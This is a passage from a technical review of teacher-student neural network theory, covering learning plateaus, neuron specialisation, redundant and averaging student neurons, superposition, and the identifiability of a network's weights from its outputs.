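Saad and Solla's equations of motion give the same values for the plateau. The error there is about 96% lower than the zero student's, yet each student vector lies at 45° to both teacher vectors. The two student neurons compute the same number, and neither corresponds to any one teacher neuron.

The student can do this well because the S-shaped activation function is nearly straight for moderate inputs. The teacher's output is therefore close to a multiple of $\rho_1 + \rho_2$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the summed inputs to its two neurons. Even the best linear function, $(\rho_1 + \rho_2)/\sqrt{\pi}$, has an error of only $1/3 - 1/\pi$, or about 0.015.

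The remaining mistakes occur on less common inputs. Suppose one input gives $\rho_1 = \rho_2 = 1.5$ and another gives $\rho_1 = 3$ and $\rho_2 = 0$. The teacher outputs 1.73 for the first and 1.00 for the second, because a single neuron can't contribute more than 1. The plateau student's output depends only on the total, which is 3 for both inputs, so it outputs 1.56 for each.

Larger networks have a similar plateau. With three neurons in each network, the plateau error is 0.0203, about 4.1% of the 0.5 error of a student that always outputs zero. As both networks grow, this percentage rises towards $1 - 3/\pi$, or about 4.5%. This agrees with the limit for very wide teachers in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021).

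### How the symmetry breaks

The plateau is a balance point of the equations, but an unstable one. Suppose that student neuron 1 leans slightly towards teacher neuron 1, so that its overlaps with the two teacher neurons are $1/\sqrt{6} + r$ and $1/\sqrt{6} - r$, and that student neuron 2 leans equally towards teacher neuron 2. Student neuron 2 now supplies less of the output along teacher neuron 1's direction. This shortfall pulls student neuron 1 further towards teacher neuron 1, and the same thing happens with the roles exchanged. Other terms in the equations pull the neurons back towards symmetry, but they are slightly weaker, so the lean grows in proportion to its size:

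$$\frac{dr}{d\alpha} = \frac{\eta}{\tau}\, r, \qquad \tau = \frac{\pi}{2K} \sqrt{2K - 1}\, (2K + 1)^{3/2} .$$

Saad and Solla derived this time constant when the student and teacher each have $K$ neurons. It is about 15.2 for two neurons and approaches $2\pi K$ as $K$ grows. With two neurons, a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, the lean takes about 152,000 examples to grow by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. Near the plateau, the lean grows only if the two student neurons lean towards different teacher neurons, and training pushes them back if both lean towards the same one.

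The random initial weights determine which student neuron comes to match which teacher neuron, and they affect how long the plateau lasts. Because the asymmetry grows exponentially, making it ten times smaller at the start adds roughly $35/\eta$ to the plateau for two neurons, measured in rescaled time $\alpha$. Saad and Solla started their calculations with overlaps of at most $10^{-12}$, whereas random vectors of standard length with 10,000 components have overlaps of about 0.01. Real networks of this size should therefore leave the plateau much sooner than in their curves. According to the equations, a student with exactly equal overlaps would never leave it.

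| State of the two-neuron student | Overlap with its eventual partner | Overlap with the other teacher neuron | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Plateau | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.0116 |
| Early specialisation | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.0104 |
| Complete specialisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A small difference between a student neuron's overlaps with the teacher neurons leaves the error unchanged to first order, so the error curve shows little early sign of specialisation. In the table's third row, each student neuron has clearly begun to align with one teacher neuron, but the error is only about a tenth below its plateau value. After that, the larger overlaps grow towards one, the smaller ones shrink to zero, and the two student vectors become perpendicular.

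When the learning rate is small, the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to it. A higher rate also raises the error during the plateau, because the random part of each update lengthens the student vectors and the excess length adds to the error.

Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry between the student's neurons when the teacher's neurons are more alike, with more correlated weight vectors. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the network's output, produced no plateau at low learning rates, whatever the correlation. So the plateau depends on the training rule as well as the symmetry between the neurons.

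### Low error without matching neurons

If a researcher stopped training on the plateau, the student would produce good outputs but use a different mechanism from the teacher's. Testing it on inputs such as $\rho_1 = 3$, $\rho_2 = 0$ would reveal the difference, but the average error alone would not.

A wide student's output can agree even more closely with its teacher's without their neurons matching. Zhou and colleagues trained wide students on equally wide teachers and found that, unless the activation function was odd, like tanh, the students first learned a quadratic approximation of the teacher. At that stage, the student's weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's, and $\sum_i w_{ia} w_{ib}$ is also the same in both networks for every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$. Many different sets of vectors satisfy these conditions, so each student vector can be a blend of many teacher vectors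 and overlap only slightly with any one of them.

The next stage depends on the activation function. With $g(z) = z + (z^2 - 1)/2$, the quadratic approximation describes the teacher exactly, and the error falls to zero without specialisation. With the ReLU, the S-shaped tanh and the ELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), the approximation leaves some error. Each student neuron then came to match an individual teacher neuron, and the overlaps between matched neurons eventually approached one.

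In these networks, student neurons specialise because doing so reduces the remaining error. If a blended solution already has zero error, gradient descent will not replace it with one in which student neurons match teacher neurons.

### Activation functions or initial weights

Researchers disagree about why some students specialise and others don't. Goldt and colleagues pointed to the activation function. When their students had fixed output weights and more neurons than the teacher, those with S-shaped activation functions specialised and those with ReLU didn't. Goldt and colleagues attributed this to how easily different numbers of ReLU neurons can express the same sum. For example, a ReLU neuron with weight vector $w$ has the same output as two ReLU neurons with weight vector $w/2$ added together. S-shaped neurons with fixed output weights can't be split this way, because halving the input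 to an S-shaped curve doesn't halve its output.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, argue that the initial weights matter more than the activation function. With carefully chosen initial weights, they trained a ReLU student that specialised and a student with an S-shaped activation function that did not, the reverse of the earlier result. Goldt and colleagues' comparison could not separate the two explanations because they had changed both the activation function and the initial weights. They drew the initial weights with variance one for networks with S-shaped activation functions, but with variance $1/\sqrt{N}$ for ReLU networks, which is about 0.036 for 784 inputs.

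Other experiments confirm that ReLUs do not prevent specialisation. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, analysed two ReLU student neurons learning from two ReLU teacher neurons of different lengths. The student passed through a plateau, as students with S-shaped activations do. The equations had two stable solutions, one for each way of pairing the neurons, and both aligned the student perfectly with the teacher. Simulations with 1,000 inputs followed the predicted curves closely. Citton and colleagues started each student neuron with a tiny overlap with its own teacher neuron, but Zhou and colleagues' wide ReLU students specialised from random weights. In both studies the student and teacher had the same number of neurons, whereas Goldt and colleagues' ReLU students had three more than their teacher.

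Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "specialisation". For Goldt and colleagues, two student neurons that both align with the same teacher neuron have specialised. Jarvis and colleagues count such duplication as a lack of specialisation, because they ask whether the student relies on as few neurons as possible. They measure this with the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is neuron $i$'s share of either the total output weight or the total squared length of the weight vectors. For two neurons, the entropy is zero when one has the entire share and $\log 2$ when they share equally.

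Duplication also depends on which weights are trained. Jarvis and colleagues train the output weights, which makes duplication easy even for S-shaped neurons, because two copies of a teacher neuron reproduce it exactly if their output weights add up to the teacher's.

Their systematic comparison used one teacher neuron and two student neurons. They set the student's initial output weights to $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$, so that $\theta = 0$ gives all the output weight to one neuron and $\theta = \pi/4$ divides it equally. The asymmetry between these two weights had the strongest effect on the final entropy, for both ReLU and S-shaped students, and the overall size of the initial weights in each layer also mattered. With only one teacher neuron, the experiment can't show how students separate several teacher neurons, which is the problem on Saad and Solla's plateau. The paper's evidence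 on that problem is mainly the pair of reversed examples.

These results are consistent if the activation function, the number of neurons and the choice of trainable weights determine which solutions have zero error, while the initial weights influence which of those solutions training reaches. When the student and teacher are committee machines of equal size with S-shaped activation functions, the student has zero error only if its neurons match the teacher's. The initial weights then mainly affect which neurons pair up and how long matching takes. Extra student neurons or trainable output weights allow more solutions, so the initial weights have more influence over the mechanism the student learns.

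### Competing pathways

Jarvis and colleagues explain the effect of the initial weights with a simpler network in which two linear hidden neurons learn a single linear target. Each neuron forms a pathway from input to output, with input weights $w$ and an output weight $h$. Once $w$ points along the target direction, one number, $\omega = h\|w\|$, describes how much of the target the pathway supplies. The pathways compete because both train on the same remaining error. If one supplies nearly the whole target before the other starts to grow, little error is left to train the other, which stays almost inactive.

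A pathway's speed depends on its weight imbalance, $\lambda = h^2 - \|w\|^2$. Gradient descent with small steps changes $h^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ by equal amounts, so $\lambda$ keeps its initial value throughout training. For uncorrelated inputs of variance one and a target of strength $s$, pathway 1 follows

$$\frac{d\omega_1}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + 4\omega_1^2}\; (s - \omega_1 - \omega_2),$$

with time measured in units set by the learning rate. The equation for pathway 2 has the same form. The factor in brackets is the part of the target that neither pathway yet supplies, and the square root equals $h^2 + \|w\|^2$ for pathway 1. A balanced pathway with tiny weights has a tiny square root and starts slowly. An imbalanced pathway has at least one sizeable weight, so it can grow at once even when $\omega_1$ is near zero.

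When $s = 1$ and each pathway trains alone, a balanced pathway that starts at $\omega = 0.001$ needs about 3.5 units of time to supply half the target, while an imbalanced pathway with $\lambda = 2$ needs about 0.33 even if it starts at zero. When the two train together, the imbalanced pathway supplies nearly all of the target, and the balanced one grows only from 0.001 to about 0.0024 as the error falls to zero.

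If both pathways are balanced, their ratio never changes, so a student that starts with them at 0.002 and 0.001 ends with them supplying two thirds and one third of the target. The outcome therefore depends on the difference in imbalance between the pathways, and Jarvis and colleagues' calculations over a range of values are consistent with this. Making the faster pathway more imbalanced favours a single active neuron, and making the slower one more imbalanced counteracts this.

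The argument assumes that the input weights align with the target early in training. It also uses a linear network, which computes the same function however the target is divided among its neurons. This makes it a good model of how redundant neurons jointly represent a target. The plateau has a different cause, since neurons with S-shaped activation functions have to develop different weights before the error can reach zero.

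### Experiments with autoencoders

Jarvis and colleagues tested the prediction on a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty encourages the variables to represent separate properties. The images came from 3DShapes, an artificial dataset in which properties such as the object's colour and shape vary independently. The researchers multiplied the usual initial weights in the encoder's earlier layers by a gain $g$ and those in its final layer by $1/g$. A gain below one therefore made the final layer's weights relatively large, the kind of imbalance the theory favours.

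They varied the gain from 0.3 to 3, with four runs at each setting. Lower gains gave better disentanglement scores, meaning that individual latent variables corresponded more closely to individual properties, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same. In one example with a gain of 0.3, changing a single latent variable altered one property of the image, whereas with a gain of 2 it altered several. As on the plateau, one could not tell from the outputs how the network had organised the information. The experiment covers only one dataset and one architecture, and Jarvis and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

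Another experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. It had 2,048 hidden neurons and was trained on the activations of 16 latent variables from an autoencoder for handwritten digits. Sparse autoencoders normally need a penalty on hidden activity to keep most neurons silent. Jarvis and colleagues trained one version with the penalty and one without, and made the initial output weights progressively larger than the input weights. As this imbalance grew, each neuron responded to far fewer images in the version without the penalty, but the imbalance made no difference in the version with it.

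Initial weights alone could make the hidden activity sparser over ten runs. The researchers measured only how many images activated each neuron, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sparser neurons represented more meaningful features.

A student's internal organisation also affects how much it forgets of one task when it learns another. Jarvis and colleagues trained students on one teacher and then on a second, using separate output weights for each task. Students that had spread the first task across many neurons reused all their neurons for the second, and they forgot less the more similar the two tasks were. Students that had concentrated the first task in a few neurons, and could recruit idle ones for the second, forgot most when the tasks were moderately similar.

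Elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. It worked well when some of the student's neurons were idle. When all the neurons were equally important, it either prevented the student from learning the second task or failed to stop it from forgetting the first.

### Lazy and rich training

The size of the initial output can determine whether hidden neurons move towards the teacher's at all. An example is the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced with a 200-neuron ReLU student and a three-neuron teacher. The student computes

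$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{s}{200} \sum_{i=1}^{200} v_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

where $s$ is now the fixed output multiplier. Training was rich at $s = 0.1$ and lazy at $s = 30$.

The difference comes from how far the weights must move to change the output. A small change in a weight changes the output in proportion to $s$. If everything else is equal, the student with $s = 30$ needs changes 300 times smaller than the student with $s = 0.1$ to produce the same correction. Its weights can stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$ that a first-order approximation describes the whole of training:

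$$\hat{y}(x; \theta) \approx \hat{y}(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta \hat{y}(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0) .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The gradient on the right depends on the input and the initial weights, but not on anything the student learns. Training therefore only adjusts how the student combines a fixed set of functions of the input, which is called lazy training.

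For a ReLU neuron, these functions are linear on one side of a boundary and zero on the other, and the random initial weights fix the boundary. The student has 200 such boundaries in only two dimensions, so some are likely to lie near each of the teacher's three. The lazy student can therefore approximate the teacher without turning any of its neurons towards a teacher neuron.

In the rich run, small weight changes alter the output too little to remove the error, so the weights must grow substantially, and the neurons turn as they grow. Many student neurons end up near each of the teacher's directions, whereas in Saad and Solla's equal-sized networks each student neuron pairs with one teacher neuron.

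The same choice arises when researchers make networks wider. If they divide the output of a network with $n$ hidden neurons by $\sqrt{n}$, training becomes lazy as $n$ grows, because tiny changes to many neurons add up to a large change in the output. Dividing by $n$ makes each neuron change more and keeps training rich even at infinite width. Simon and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning but agree that it requires hidden activations to change during training, so the lazy limit doesn't count.

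Rich training doesn't guarantee that student neurons match teacher neurons. On the plateau, the two-neuron student's weight vectors have moved into the plane of the teacher's vectors, but the student doesn't yet distinguish between the two teacher neurons. Jarvis and colleagues also trained students in the rich regime, and these ended up either concentrated or redundant depending on their initial weights.

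## Students larger or smaller than their teacher

Most of the students described so far had as many hidden neurons as their teacher. Outside such experiments, nobody knows how many components the true mechanism has, so a network will usually have too many neurons or too few. If it has too many, some will be redundant, and if it has too few, one neuron may have to represent several of the true components.

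### Spare neurons at zero error

Take a teacher with one hidden neuron, whose weight vector is $w^*$ and whose output weight is 1, and a student with two hidden neurons and trainable output weights. The student's output equals the teacher's on every input in each of these cases:

| Solution | First neuron's weight vector | First output weight | Second neuron's weight vector | Second output weight |
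|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal copies | $w^*$ | 0.5 | $w^*$ | 0.5 |
| Opposed copies | $w^*$ | 5 | $w^*$ | −4 |
| Silent spare | $w^*$ | 1 | anything | 0 |

The first two students duplicate the teacher's neuron and split its output weight. Any split works if the two output weights add up to 1. In the third student, the spare neuron's weight vector can point anywhere because its output weight is zero. In a student with three neurons, two spare neurons can also share any weight vector and cancel each other with opposite output weights, such as 3 and −3.

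These students would look very different to someone inspecting their neurons one at a time. A common test is ablation, which means deleting a neuron and measuring how much the error rises. Suppose the activation function is S-shaped and $w^*$ has the standard length, so the teacher's squared output averages $1/3$. Deleting the first neuron from the student with opposed copies changes its output by five times the teacher's output, and the error rises from zero to $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 25 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 4.2$. Deleting the second neuron instead gives an error of 2.7. By comparison, a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 0.17. Both neurons therefore seem essential and seem to work against each other, although one neuron could reproduce the teacher's output alone. In the student with the silent spare, deleting the second neuron has no effect, however meaningful its weight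 vector looks.

### Connected families of solutions

The three solutions in the table belong to one continuous family. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes a path through this family along which the student's output never changes. First, the silent spare's weight vector turns until it equals $w^*$. Output weight then shifts from the first neuron to the spare, with the total staying at 1. When the first neuron's output weight reaches zero, the two neurons have exchanged roles, and the first neuron's weight vector is free to move.

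An extra neuron can also connect separate zero-error solutions in larger networks. If a four-neuron student can match a four-neuron teacher in only one way, apart from reordering, it has 24 separate zero-error solutions, one for each order of its neurons. For a five-neuron student, Şimşek and colleagues derived a formula that gives 360 flat pieces, and they proved that all the pieces join into a single connected set.

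For some activation functions, they also proved that this set contains every zero-error solution. The function must be smooth and non-zero at zero, with infinitely many non-zero derivatives there of both even and odd order, which rules out mirror symmetries. The student must also match the teacher over the whole input space. If the student's neurons are then grouped by weight vector, the output weights in each group add up to the teacher's output weight if the vector belongs to a teacher neuron, and to zero otherwise. These totals are the same across the set, while individual output weights vary, so the groups reveal the teacher's mechanism more reliably than single neurons do.

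Şimşek and colleagues checked this with a suitable activation function, a teacher with four neurons and 50 students with ten neurons each. All the students reached errors below $10^{-16}$, and each of their 500 neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group with no net effect. Of the ineffective neurons, 34 were silent on their own, 54 belonged to pairs that cancelled out, and the rest formed larger groups.

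Many standard activation functions don't meet the conditions, and they allow more variety. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) catalogued the additional possibilities in *Expand-and-Cluster*. For S-shaped functions such as tanh, reversing the signs of a neuron's weight vector and output weight leaves its contribution unchanged. For ReLUs, $g(z) = z + g(-z)$, so a student neuron can point in the opposite direction to its teacher neuron if other neurons supply the missing linear term $z$. If neurons have biases (constants added to their inputs), a neuron with a zero weight vector can contribute a constant. Martinelli and colleagues argue that a zero-error student still contains every teacher neuron's weight vector at least once, up to a change of sign or length, and methods for recovering a teacher's weights depend on this.

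### What training does with spare neurons

Extra neurons make it easier for a student to reach zero error. With a four-neuron teacher, Şimşek and colleagues found that students with five neurons reached zero error from only some of 50 random starting points, while students with 45 neurons did so consistently. They attribute this to points with zero gradient that a wide network inherits from narrower ones, since training can stall near them. When a student is only slightly larger than a large teacher, these points form many more flat pieces than the zero-error solutions do. In a much larger student, the zero-error pieces outnumber the others.

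The fixed output weights can affect whether spare neurons become inactive or become copies. In the committee machines that Goldt and colleagues trained, every output weight was one, so two copies of a teacher neuron with an S-shaped activation function would have contributed twice the correct amount. The spare neurons behaved as though they were learning from teacher neurons with zero weights. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) used students with five times as many neurons as their teachers and scaled the output weights so that each student neuron contributed a fifth as much as a teacher neuron. Training then drove the students towards groups of copies, one group for each teacher neuron.

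Mele and colleagues picked out a minimal set of neurons from such groups without using the labels or the teacher's weights. They recorded only whether each hidden neuron's output was positive or negative and counted how often each pattern of signs occurred. They then searched for the subset of neurons from which they could best reconstruct these frequencies. The best subsets represented the teacher's neurons with as little duplication as possible, and included extra neurons to the extent that the copies still differed.

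Silent neurons can do harm if the labels are noisy. For S-shaped neurons with fixed output weights and a small learning rate, Goldt and colleagues found a final error of

$$\epsilon_g \approx \frac{\sigma^2 \eta}{2\pi}\left(L + \frac{M}{\sqrt{3}}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of teacher neurons and $L$ the number of spare student neurons. A spare neuron carries no information about the teacher but still picks up noise, and it adds about 1.7 times as much error as a neuron that matches a teacher neuron. Doubling the student's width from four to eight, with a four-neuron teacher, makes the final error about 2.7 times larger. When they trained the output weights as well, the error of students with S-shaped neurons fell as the students grew. Goldt and colleagues attribute this to an averaging effect among the student's neurons.

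Extra student neurons can also slow training. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, studied a one-neuron ReLU teacher with noiseless labels and fixed output weights. A one-neuron student's error falls exponentially with training time $t$. They proved that with two or more student neurons and small random initial weights, the error falls only as $t^{-3}$, so doubling the training time divides it by eight.

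The slowdown comes from small differences in direction among the student's neurons. Late in training, their weight vectors add up almost exactly to the teacher's, so the student is wrong mainly on inputs that activate some of its neurons and not others. If the vectors differ by a small angle $\theta$, the share of such inputs and the typical error on them are both proportional to $\theta$. The average squared error is therefore proportional to $\theta^3$, and its slope to $\theta^2$. Because the slope falls as $\theta^2$, $\theta$ shrinks only as $1/t$, where $t$ is training time.

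### Deep ReLU networks

*Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2020) extended these ideas to deeper networks and dropped the assumption of Gaussian inputs. The student and teacher have the same depth, and each student layer is at least as wide as the teacher's. The theorems describe students for which the gradient is zero, or very small, at every training example, but they don't show that training produces such students.

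The simplest theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that no two teacher neurons have parallel weight vectors, and that the training data fill a region crossed by every teacher neuron's boundary, where the neuron switches from inactive to active. If some student neuron is active along part of a teacher neuron's boundary, and the two neurons' output weight vectors aren't perpendicular, then at least one student neuron has exactly the same boundary as that teacher neuron.

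The proof relies on the crease in a ReLU's output along its boundary. Wherever a student neuron is active, its gradient signal is a weighted sum of the outputs of all the teacher and student neurons. If this signal is zero throughout a region, the creases there must cancel, and a teacher neuron's crease can only be cancelled by one or more student neurons with a crease in the same place. The same argument applies to a student neuron that matches no teacher neuron. If enough other student neurons are active along its boundary, its output weights must be zero or cancel those of other student neurons with the same boundary.

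For deeper networks, the theorem covers only the lowest hidden layer, and the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with depth because each layer bends the boundaries of the next. In Tian's experiments with four-layer students twice as wide as their teacher, though, neurons in every layer came to match teacher neurons, most closely in the lowest layer.

Tian also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The teacher was a network trained on the photographs and then pruned to keep its strongest neurons. For each teacher neuron, Tian found the student neuron with the most strongly correlated activity, then averaged these correlations over each layer. Wider students had higher averages in every layer and classified new photographs more accurately. However, a wider student has more neurons that could match each teacher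 neuron, which tends to raise the average even if the student hasn't learned better. Correlated activity is also weaker evidence of a match than equal weight vectors.

### Nearly identical neurons

Two student neurons can be almost identical without being redundant. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found long channels in which the error falls extremely slowly while two neurons' weight vectors approach each other and their output weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative. Write the weight vectors as $w + \varepsilon u$ and $w - \varepsilon u$, where $u$ has length one, and the output weights as $\tfrac{c}{2} + \tfrac{a}{2\varepsilon}$ and $\tfrac{c}{2} - \tfrac{a}{2\varepsilon}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the pair's combined output approaches

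$$c\, g(w \cdot x) + a\,(u \cdot x)\, g'(w \cdot x).$$

The first term is an ordinary neuron. The second term comes from the small difference between the two neurons, which the large output weights magnify. This term is a linear function of the input, $u \cdot x$, multiplied by a gate, $g'(w \cdot x)$, that lets it through for some inputs and suppresses it for others. With $a = c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output weights are 50.5 and −49.5. A researcher who merged the pair as duplicates would keep one neuron with an output weight of 1 and lose the gated term.

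The slope along a channel shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$, so a student inside one seems to be at an ordinary flat minimum. The error surface becomes steeper in other directions, and gradient descent with a fixed step size gets stuck near the channel's entrance. Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks from standard random weights on several regression tasks. A substantial share of runs on every task ended in channels, more often when the target was rough. These runs had errors similar to those of other solutions.

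In one example, the teacher was a sum of two S-shaped neurons with biases, and the student had two neurons without biases. The student's error was lowest at the infinite end of a channel. Having the same number of neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that the student's components will match the teacher's if the two networks use different kinds of neuron.

### Copying or averaging

When a student has $K$ neurons and its teacher has $M > K$, each student neuron could copy one teacher neuron or average several. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) examines which is better for S-shaped neurons and Gaussian inputs. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of unit length, its output weights are all one, and both layers of the student are trainable.

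With a single student neuron, the best weight vector points equally towards all $M$ teacher vectors. Its squared length is $1/(2M-1)$ of a teacher vector's, its output weight is $M$, and its error is

$$\epsilon(M) = \frac{M}{6} - \frac{M^2}{\pi} \arcsin \frac{1}{2M}.$$

For $M = 2$, the error is 0.0116, the same as on the plateau of the two-neuron student in the previous section. The two solutions compute the same function, because two identical neurons with output weights of one are equivalent to one neuron with an output weight of two. Only the two-neuron student can reduce its error further, by specialising.

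Şimşek and colleagues considered "copy-average" configurations for students with $K > 1$ neurons, but fewer than the teacher. These configurations divide the teacher's neurons into $K$ groups and assign one student neuron to each group, with the best weights for that group alone. A student neuron assigned to a group of one copies that teacher neuron. S-shaped neurons with perpendicular weight vectors have uncorrelated outputs, so the total error is the sum of the groups' errors. The researchers proved that the gradient is zero at every copy-average configuration, and that the best one has $K - 1$ copies and one neuron that averages all the remaining teacher neurons.

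The error formula shows why, for example with two student neurons and six teacher neurons:

| Configuration | Generalisation error |
|---|---|
| Copy one, average five | 0.0362 |
| Average two, average four | 0.0400 |
| Average three, average three | 0.0406 |
| Copy two, ignore four | 0.667 |

Adding a second teacher neuron to a group raises the error by 0.0116, but adding a fifth raises it by only 0.0078. The error is therefore lowest when all the averaging is in one group. Ignoring teacher neurons is far worse, since each one left out adds $1/6$ to the error.

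The theorem compares copy-average configurations only with one another. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that the winner is also the best possible solution when the student is small enough relative to the teacher. They trained students from 20 random starting points for each combination of widths, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For students with 8, 12 and 16 neurons, the result depended on the ratio $K/M$:

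| Ratio of student to teacher neurons | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | Always $K-1$ copies and one average |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | Sometimes the same, sometimes $K$ approximate copies |
| About 0.6 to 0.75 | Always $K$ approximate copies, with a higher error than the best copy-average configuration |
| Above about 0.75 | Always $K$ approximate copies, with a lower error than any copy-average configuration |

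Between 0.6 and 0.75, every run reached a worse solution than one the researchers could write down exactly. Near the boundaries, a small change in width can change the student's whole organisation. ReLU students reached similar arrangements, but with inexact copies and averages. Researchers don't yet know whether the pattern holds for correlated inputs, or for teachers whose neurons overlap or differ in strength.

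### Averaging and superposition

A student neuron that averages five teacher neurons looks like a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts. Trained networks often contain neurons of the second kind, and the usual explanation for them is superposition, the hypothesis that a network's limited width forces it to encode different features in directions that aren't perpendicular (*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, 2026).

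Superposition works best when the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as directions 120° apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, projecting the stored vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers all three features exactly. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength.

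*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) builds this compression into a teacher-student model. A fixed random projection maps the student's sparse input features into fewer dimensions, and a ReLU with a trainable bias reduces the resulting interference. This student has too few dimensions to store its features separately, whereas the student in the copy-or-average problem has too few neurons to compute the teacher's separate nonlinear functions, and its inputs aren't sparse.

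Superposition and averaging also differ in how much information they preserve. Superposed features remain distinguishable as long as few are active together. An averaging neuron's activation depends only on the sum of the five teacher neurons' inputs, so it can't be used to identify which input was large, even if the other four were zero. Methods that separate superposed features therefore can't recover the individual inputs from that activation.

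Narrow students of real networks may do something in between. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used a trained layer of 10,240 neurons from Google's Gemma 3 4B language model as the teacher. They trained students with the same type of neuron to reproduce the layer's outputs on ordinary text. They counted a teacher neuron as matched if its input and output weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single student neuron.

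| Student neurons | Teacher neurons matched | Share if nearly every student neuron were a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% |

The narrower students copied far fewer neurons than they had room for, unlike the students in the idealised problem. Their outputs deteriorated much less. The widest student left 2.3% of the variance in the teacher's output unexplained, and the narrowest left 15.2%. The matched teacher neurons tended to be the most active ones, especially for the narrowest students.

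Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how the 2,560-neuron student handled one unmatched teacher neuron, which responds to an opening bracket before an aside. Several of the student's punctuation neurons, including one for dashes, pushed the output in roughly the right direction on the same words, which the researchers interpret as superposition. The broader evidence is weaker. They could use the student's activations to predict a median of 62% of the variance in the activity of unmatched neurons that seemed to be represented this way, but also 53% for comparable neurons that did not.

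## Recovering a teacher's weights from its outputs

Martinelli and colleagues argue that a zero-error student contains all of its teacher's weight vectors. If so, someone who can choose a network's inputs and read its outputs could train students on those input-output pairs and look for the network's weights in the students. This requires that the outputs determine the weights, and that the students approximate the network's function closely enough for their own weights to reveal the network's.

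### Symmetries

Some changes to a network's weights never affect its outputs, so no query can detect them. Take the two-neuron network

$$f(x) = 2\,g(x_1 + x_2) - 3\,g(x_1 - 2x_2).$$

Each row of the table rewrites the same function with different weights.

| Change | Activation functions that allow it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | All | $-3\,g(x_1 - 2x_2) + 2\,g(x_1 + x_2)$ |
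| Reverse every sign in the second neuron | Odd functions such as tanh, for which $g(-z) = -g(z)$ | $2\,g(x_1 + x_2) + 3\,g(-x_1 + 2x_2)$ |
| Multiply the first neuron's input weights by 4 and divide its output weight by 4 | ReLU, for which $g(cz) = c\,g(z)$ when $c > 0$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,g(4x_1 + 4x_2) - 3\,g(x_1 - 2x_2)$ |

A tanh network with $n$ neurons has $n! \times 2^n$ equivalent weight settings, because swapping neurons or flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. That is 8 settings for two neurons and 384 for four. A ReLU network has infinitely many because its weights can also be rescaled, but fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector prevents this. The weights are identifiable if symmetries like these connect every pair of settings with the same outputs. These symmetries don't matter much to someone interpreting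 the network, because each neuron still makes the same contribution to the output.

Attention layers, which let a transformer combine information from different positions in a text, have another symmetry. Each attention head uses a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$, but its output depends on them only through the product $QK^\top$, so doubling $Q$ and halving $K$ changes nothing. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) therefore considers only such combined matrices. If one layer makes the vectors at all positions equal, even the product $QK^\top$ in later layers can't be recovered, because the attention scores there no longer affect the output.

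### Uniqueness theorems

Sussmann proved the classical uniqueness theorem in 1992 for two-layer tanh networks with biases:

$$f(x) = s + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \tanh(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The theorem applies to irreducible networks, which have no redundant neurons. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists four ways a network can fail this condition: an output weight $a_i$ is zero, a weight vector $w_i$ is zero, two neurons have the same weight vector and bias, or one neuron's weight vector and bias are the negatives of another's. Two irreducible networks that compute the same function have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips.

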